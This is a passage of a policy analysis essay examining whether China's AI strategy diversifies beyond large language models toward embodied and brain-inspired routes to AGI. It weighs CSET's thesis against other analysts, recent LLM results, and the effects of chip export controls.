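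This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a country must choose between the two goals, but it shows only that they are compatible. It also makes CSET's claim harder to test, because if every useful robot counts as a step towards AGI, no amount of practical policy could count against the claim. Hannas and colleagues concede that some of this research may simply produce better robots.

Johnson goes further than CSET and calls AGI a top priority of Party planning. His strongest evidence is the direction of policy over seven years. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into the uncharted zones of AI. Beijing founded BIGAI two years later, and provinces then started their own general AI programmes. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on general AI that included embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and that month Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive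 opportunity". Johnson sees frontier research and practical use as two pillars of one strategy. So many parts of the state would probably not keep returning to general AI if the leadership did not care about it.

Some of Johnson's evidence is weaker. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The industry ministry met in June 2025 to plan the use of "general large models" (通用大模型) in manufacturing, and Johnson concluded from this that AGI was now at the core of industrial strategy. That standard is too broad, because it would count a factory's use of a chatbot as pursuing AGI. He also cites a contest in Anhui province for "general AI innovation applications", whose winners could receive subsidies, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they brought their projects to the province. This is one of the few examples in the debate that involve actual money, and the money was for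 applications. If Johnson is right to count general large models as AGI, much of his evidence supports the LLM route and not the alternatives.

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In her account, the ambition to build AGI comes mostly from below. Scientists who want AGI present their research in the language of the "AI+" campaign, and some of their ideas then reach the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as a machine that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. China's shortage of advanced chips also encourages researchers to favour theories of intelligence in which computing power matters less.

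If Qian is right, China has several paths partly because its scientists disagree and its chips are scarce. This explanation fits the evidence better than the "state-driven, diverse AI development plan" that Hannas and colleagues describe, though Qian sometimes infers influence from resemblance alone. For example, she traces the plan's pairing of general and industry models to Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab. But the industry ministry had already used that pairing at its June 2025 meeting, so the planners may have copied it from there.

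Lu, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, gives the state a larger but different role. He contrasts an American path centred on models with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path". He argues that the Chinese state builds computing networks and data systems and opens up places to try AI out, so that different approaches can develop, instead of betting on one technical route. He accepts that this makes coordination more expensive and breakthroughs harder to predict. Lu gives no figures and no example of an approach that survived because of this policy. But his account helps explain why the spending is so hard to sort by route, since a state computing centre can train a language model one week and a robot the next.

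### How much goes to language models?

Perhaps the most serious challenge to CSET's thesis is that China's leading AI companies mainly build LLMs, regardless of what the planners write. CSET itself acknowledged in 2022 that big-data methods received most of the resources. Qian's survey of the companies supports the same conclusion. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all putting more effort into AI that writes code, and in February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was producing 80% of its new code. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has named three bets on the way to AGI that an American lab could also have chosen: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language.

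Other companies have pursued a wider range of approaches. ByteDance and Tencent have invested more heavily in world models, which predict how surroundings will change after an action. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and Ant calls its model a step towards AGI. These projects mostly supplement large models rather than replace them, and Qian finds little agreement among the companies about which path is best.

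Nobody in this debate gives figures for how China divides its spending, computing power or staff between LLMs and the other routes. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that "significant resources" go to the alternatives but did not say how much.

Counts of companies are a poor measure of how much China backs each path. Hannas and colleagues reported in January that Beijing's Haidian district had more than 90 companies developing large models in 2024, and in December that it had 297 embodied AI companies in 2025. Embodied AI is ahead by about three to one on that count, but one developer of large models may need more money and computing power than dozens of small robot companies. The categories also overlap. In December, Hannas and colleagues listed Shanghai's Foundation Model Innovation Center as a major centre for embodied AI, but they also report that it hosted some 255 LLM companies.

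Better figures may be available for at least one funder, the National Natural Science Foundation. In 2023 CSET cited a Chinese article on the foundation's AI grants for 2021, but only to show that the foundation had funding categories that combined AI with brain science. CSET also checked whether state bodies had funded the papers it was scoring, and used the results to rank them. Adding up the foundation's grants by topic for each year would show more about what the state backs than collecting more papers would.

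## Do the limits of language models still favour the other paths?

Even if China backs every path generously, the paths other than LLMs give it an advantage only where LLMs fall short. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued that LLMs have fundamental limits, relying on the opinions of Chinese scientists and on a technical argument about how LLMs work. Nearly two years of results since then are relevant to both the opinions and the technical argument.

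### What the Chinese critics think now

Zhu, the bluntest critic, said that enlarging existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence", and compared China's progress on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory of cognitive neuroscience, also said that adding parameters would not produce true intelligence.

Hannas and colleagues quote Zeng Yi's belief that people can build AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain and its evolution. This is weaker evidence for the other paths than it first appears, because he said it in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the quotation is about AI that is good for people, not general AI.

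Most of the others wanted to add to LLMs rather than abandon them. Tang Jie thought scaling "still has a long way to go", but that human-level AI would have to be embodied. Huang Tiejun wanted models to take in information from several senses in real time. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, said LLMs could not truly understand the physical world and proposed combining them with physical laws and structured databases of facts.

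All these statements predate o1, an LLM trained to reason at length before it answers, which OpenAI released in September 2024. CSET complains that American companies promote LLMs because they profit from them, but Zhu and Zeng also had a stake in the question, since they lead rival programmes. Tang's doubts deserved more weight, because he had founded an LLM company, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

Huang has moved furthest since then. In a 2026 interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says that training transformers to predict the next token leads to general AI. He thinks today's models have already reached it "to a certain extent", if the definition does not require self-awareness. In his view, text has run short but scaling has not reached its limit, and he wants to train models on video, robot actions and laboratory measurements. He still believes that text is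 not enough for general AI, but he now expects the LLM's training method to get there with these other kinds of data.

Tang has changed the order of his priorities. In 2024 he treated embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, he said that AI would enter the physical world only after it could combine several senses and complete long tasks, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* reports that he later told Zhipu's staff in a memo to put general AI ahead of short-term commercial gains. The memo's four priorities, none of which is a robot or a model of the brain, are long tasks, teams of agents, AI that trains itself, and safety controls.

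The summit's speakers did agree that chat interfaces were nearing their limits, as Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports. They were criticising chatbots as a product, and wanted LLMs that carry out work instead of just answering questions.

Zeng and Zhu remain sceptical. In November 2025 Zeng said that current AI processes information without real understanding, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. But three months later, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described AGI as "an information processing tool with high generalization capability", a definition that an AI could meet without understanding anything.

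Zhu's institute, BIGAI, now promotes a design called CUV, for cognition, utility and value. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, presents CUV as the successor to LLMs and points to start-ups in an incubator that BIGAI helped found. These start-ups work on narrow tasks such as railway inspection and protein data. One makes RAGFlow, software that finds documents for an LLM to read.

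### Can a language model reason?

Hannas and colleagues argue that a general AI must be able to reason and to separate facts from inventions, and that LLMs have no explicit mechanism for either. Reasoning would have to "emerge" from better prediction, and no theory implies that it will. Developers can make a model write out its steps, or explore several lines of thought and compare them. CSET accepts that these methods improve results and probably explain o1's progress, but argues that they do not supply the missing "reasoning engine".

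A similar argument applies to hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state falsehoods as fact. A neural network answers new questions by filling the gaps between examples it has seen. It does not store facts separately from these guesses, so the process that lets it generalise can also produce falsehoods. Hannas and colleagues compared attempts to fix this to whack-a-mole. They thought LLMs might be good enough for work that people can check, such as cover letters, travel plans and school essays.

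Language models have since done much harder work than school essays. In July 2025, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not simply have recalled the answers. Experts marked their full proofs, so fluent writing alone would not have earned the points.

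Language models have also improved at longer practical tasks. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the figure for the best model at about an hour, on largely software tasks, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At the Beijing summit ten months later, the panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, said that agents could work in the background for three to five hours and do one to two days of human work. His estimate is much rougher than METR's measurement, but it also suggests that models can complete longer tasks than before.

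These results do not show how the models reason, and the models may have no distinct reasoning engine. But either general reasoning does not need one, or training has produced one that nobody designed. Huang answers the complaint about missing theory well by pointing out that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had fully explained flight.

CSET's argument about hallucination has held up better. An expert can catch a false proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but many answers are harder to check. At the summit, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave the example of a strong model that might complete eight or nine of a worker's ten daily tasks and a weaker one that might complete five or six. If the worker doesn't know which tasks went wrong, supervising the model takes extra effort. Better models reduce that effort, but even the strong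 model in his example fails at one or two tasks a day.

Vision has been another weakness. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen models, said at the summit that models could see very fine detail in a picture but struggled to tell left from right. This fits an argument Hannas and colleagues emphasised in December 2025, that LLMs learn from descriptions of the world rather than from the world itself.

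### Learning on the job and moving in the world

An LLM does not learn from each day's work as a person does, because its parameters stay fixed unless its developer trains it again. The model can read notes about earlier conversations, but that is not the same as acquiring a skill. In January 2026 Tang said that memory and continual learning were still inadequate. Lin found the results of work on memory disappointing, because a model that recalls past events and addresses the user by name does not seem any cleverer.

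Yao thought gradual self-improvement had already begun. He pointed to the coding tool Cursor, whose makers retrain its models every few hours on user data. This narrows the gap in practice, though the company still does the retraining. Brain-inspired research has a real opportunity to contribute here, because brains keep learning throughout life without forgetting most of what they learned before.

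Robots also lag behind. In June 2026 Zhang Yaqin said that AI in the physical world was about five years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's, and that the complexity of homes was a serious obstacle to household robots. *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026) reports that Zhang expects biological applications of AI, including BCIs, to take even longer to reach the market.

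But the LLM's method may help close this gap. Huang's institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), built a model called Emu3 that turns words, images and movements into tokens. It predicts a robot's next movement the way an LLM predicts the next word. According to Geopolitechs, it did as well as models designed specifically for robots on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm must complete several tasks in a row. This is an early result, since a simulated arm is much easier to control than a robot in a real kitchen, but a weakness of today's LLMs does not necessarily favour another path.

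### Is scale alone enough?

CSET's defenders could reply that scaling alone did not produce these results. Developers also give models tools and train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Tang described how, after Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model failed to build a working version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, the company collected many programming environments where the model could write code and learn from whether it worked. A model trained this way learns which code works, as well as what programmers usually write.

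This fairly defends the narrow claim that enlarging a text predictor is not enough, and Zhu's statement about parameters could still be true. But Hannas and colleagues made a broader technical argument, since they knew about o1 and judged that its improvements did not solve the underlying problem. The narrow claim also gives little support to the other paths, because American companies already combine scaling with reinforcement learning and tools.

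The difference between the countries is even smaller under CSET's own categories. Hannas and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as brain-inspired and credit it with the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. They also count learning in virtual environments as a form of embodiment. By those standards, an LLM that learns by running code is already partly brain-inspired and partly embodied. In CSET's translated interview *Mu-ming Poo*, Pu Muming says he expects LLMs and brain-inspired AI to converge within five years.

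### Solar panels and the fear of a monoculture

Hannas and colleagues worry that American AI research has become a "monoculture" centred on LLMs. They quote François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, who said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Companies put billions into LLMs, and universities find it harder to pursue anything else. If LLMs stalled, the United States might not be able to switch quickly to another approach.

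Even a modest chance that LLMs will fail would justify some research into alternatives, especially if they take years to develop. According to CSET, Hannas told Newsweek in comments about the Wuhan report that billions more for data centers would not be enough and that "competing approaches are needed". This is reasonable as a case for insurance against LLMs failing.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China's strategic investment in alternatives to LLMs could be more than insurance and could repeat its success with solar panels. Early this century, China decided to lead the world in solar power. Its investments made panels more efficient and cheaper to produce, and it now makes at least 75% of the world's panels.

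But solar panels already worked when China made that decision, so manufacturers knew what to improve, and subsidies and mass production could help them do it. Nobody yet knows how to build general AI from spiking neurons or a social simulator, so there is no working design to mass-produce.

Yao drew a different lesson from Chinese manufacturing. He said China quickly reproduces and improves whatever others have shown to work, but may lack people willing to bet on a new paradigm. He gave long-term memory and continual learning, which are among the main weaknesses of LLMs, as examples of problems that Chinese researchers hesitate to take on. He named OpenAI as the most likely source of the next paradigm. If he is right, the solar comparison suggests that China will be good at catching up in LLMs but not at finding a replacement for them.

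Yao was speaking mainly about companies, and state-backed institutes can take longer-term risks. Huang says BAAI's stable funding and teams let it pursue ideas that companies consider unproven. But the idea it chose was next-token prediction for every kind of data.

Western AI research is also more varied than CSET suggests. Caixin reports that David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, has raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that favours reinforcement learning over human data. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, both prominent AI researchers in the United States, are leading work on world models, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Lin said that American companies devote a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its computing power to serve customers.

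Diversifying also ties up chips and researchers on losing paths when they could be used on the leading one. LLMs might speed up work on the alternatives by designing neuromorphic chips, writing robot software or analysing brain recordings. Yao said in January that Anthropic's model Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. A country with the best LLMs might therefore catch up quickly on another path if it needed to.

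Lin pointed out that drug developers still have to wait for physical experiments, however good their AI is. Brain recordings and robot trials also take time, so a country that started early would keep part of its lead. But CSET has become cautious about whether at least one of the paths leads to AGI. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues conceded that embodiment would not automatically produce AGI, and credited the point to Riesenhuber, their former co-author.

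### Is China diversifying because it lacks chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Lin estimates that America has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. China therefore has good reason to look for methods that need less computing power, even if LLMs are the best route for anyone with enough chips. Hannas and colleagues suggest that officials may also prefer a kind of AI they can control, because LLMs are opaque and hard to censor. Both reasons would apply even if LLMs succeed, so China's interest in alternatives is weak evidence that LLMs will fail.

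Chip controls cannot be China's original reason for pursuing other paths, because the 2017 plan and the founding of BIGAI came before them, but they may have made those paths more attractive since. The Caixin commentary links President Trump's chip restrictions to China's interest in redesigning how AI thinks. In CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated interview from January 2025, Zhu complains of an American "narrative" in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries cannot overcome. He says this damages their confidence and draws investment to the United States. He presents his approach as independent thinking, though it is bound to appeal more in a country that is short of chips.

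Among China's LLM companies, the chip shortage has mostly encouraged more efficient LLMs. Lin said that having few chips forces engineers to improve algorithms and computing systems together. DeepSeek wants more chips to continue developing LLMs. According to zhangxinyue, it wrote in its V3.2 report that more GPUs would make its models significantly better.

Tang recalled that a year or two earlier, Chinese professors who wanted to work on large models had almost no GPUs. Now that many universities have them, many professors have taken up large-model research. Some of the variety in China's AI research may therefore have come from researchers who lacked the GPUs to work on LLMs, and it could shrink as chips become easier to get.
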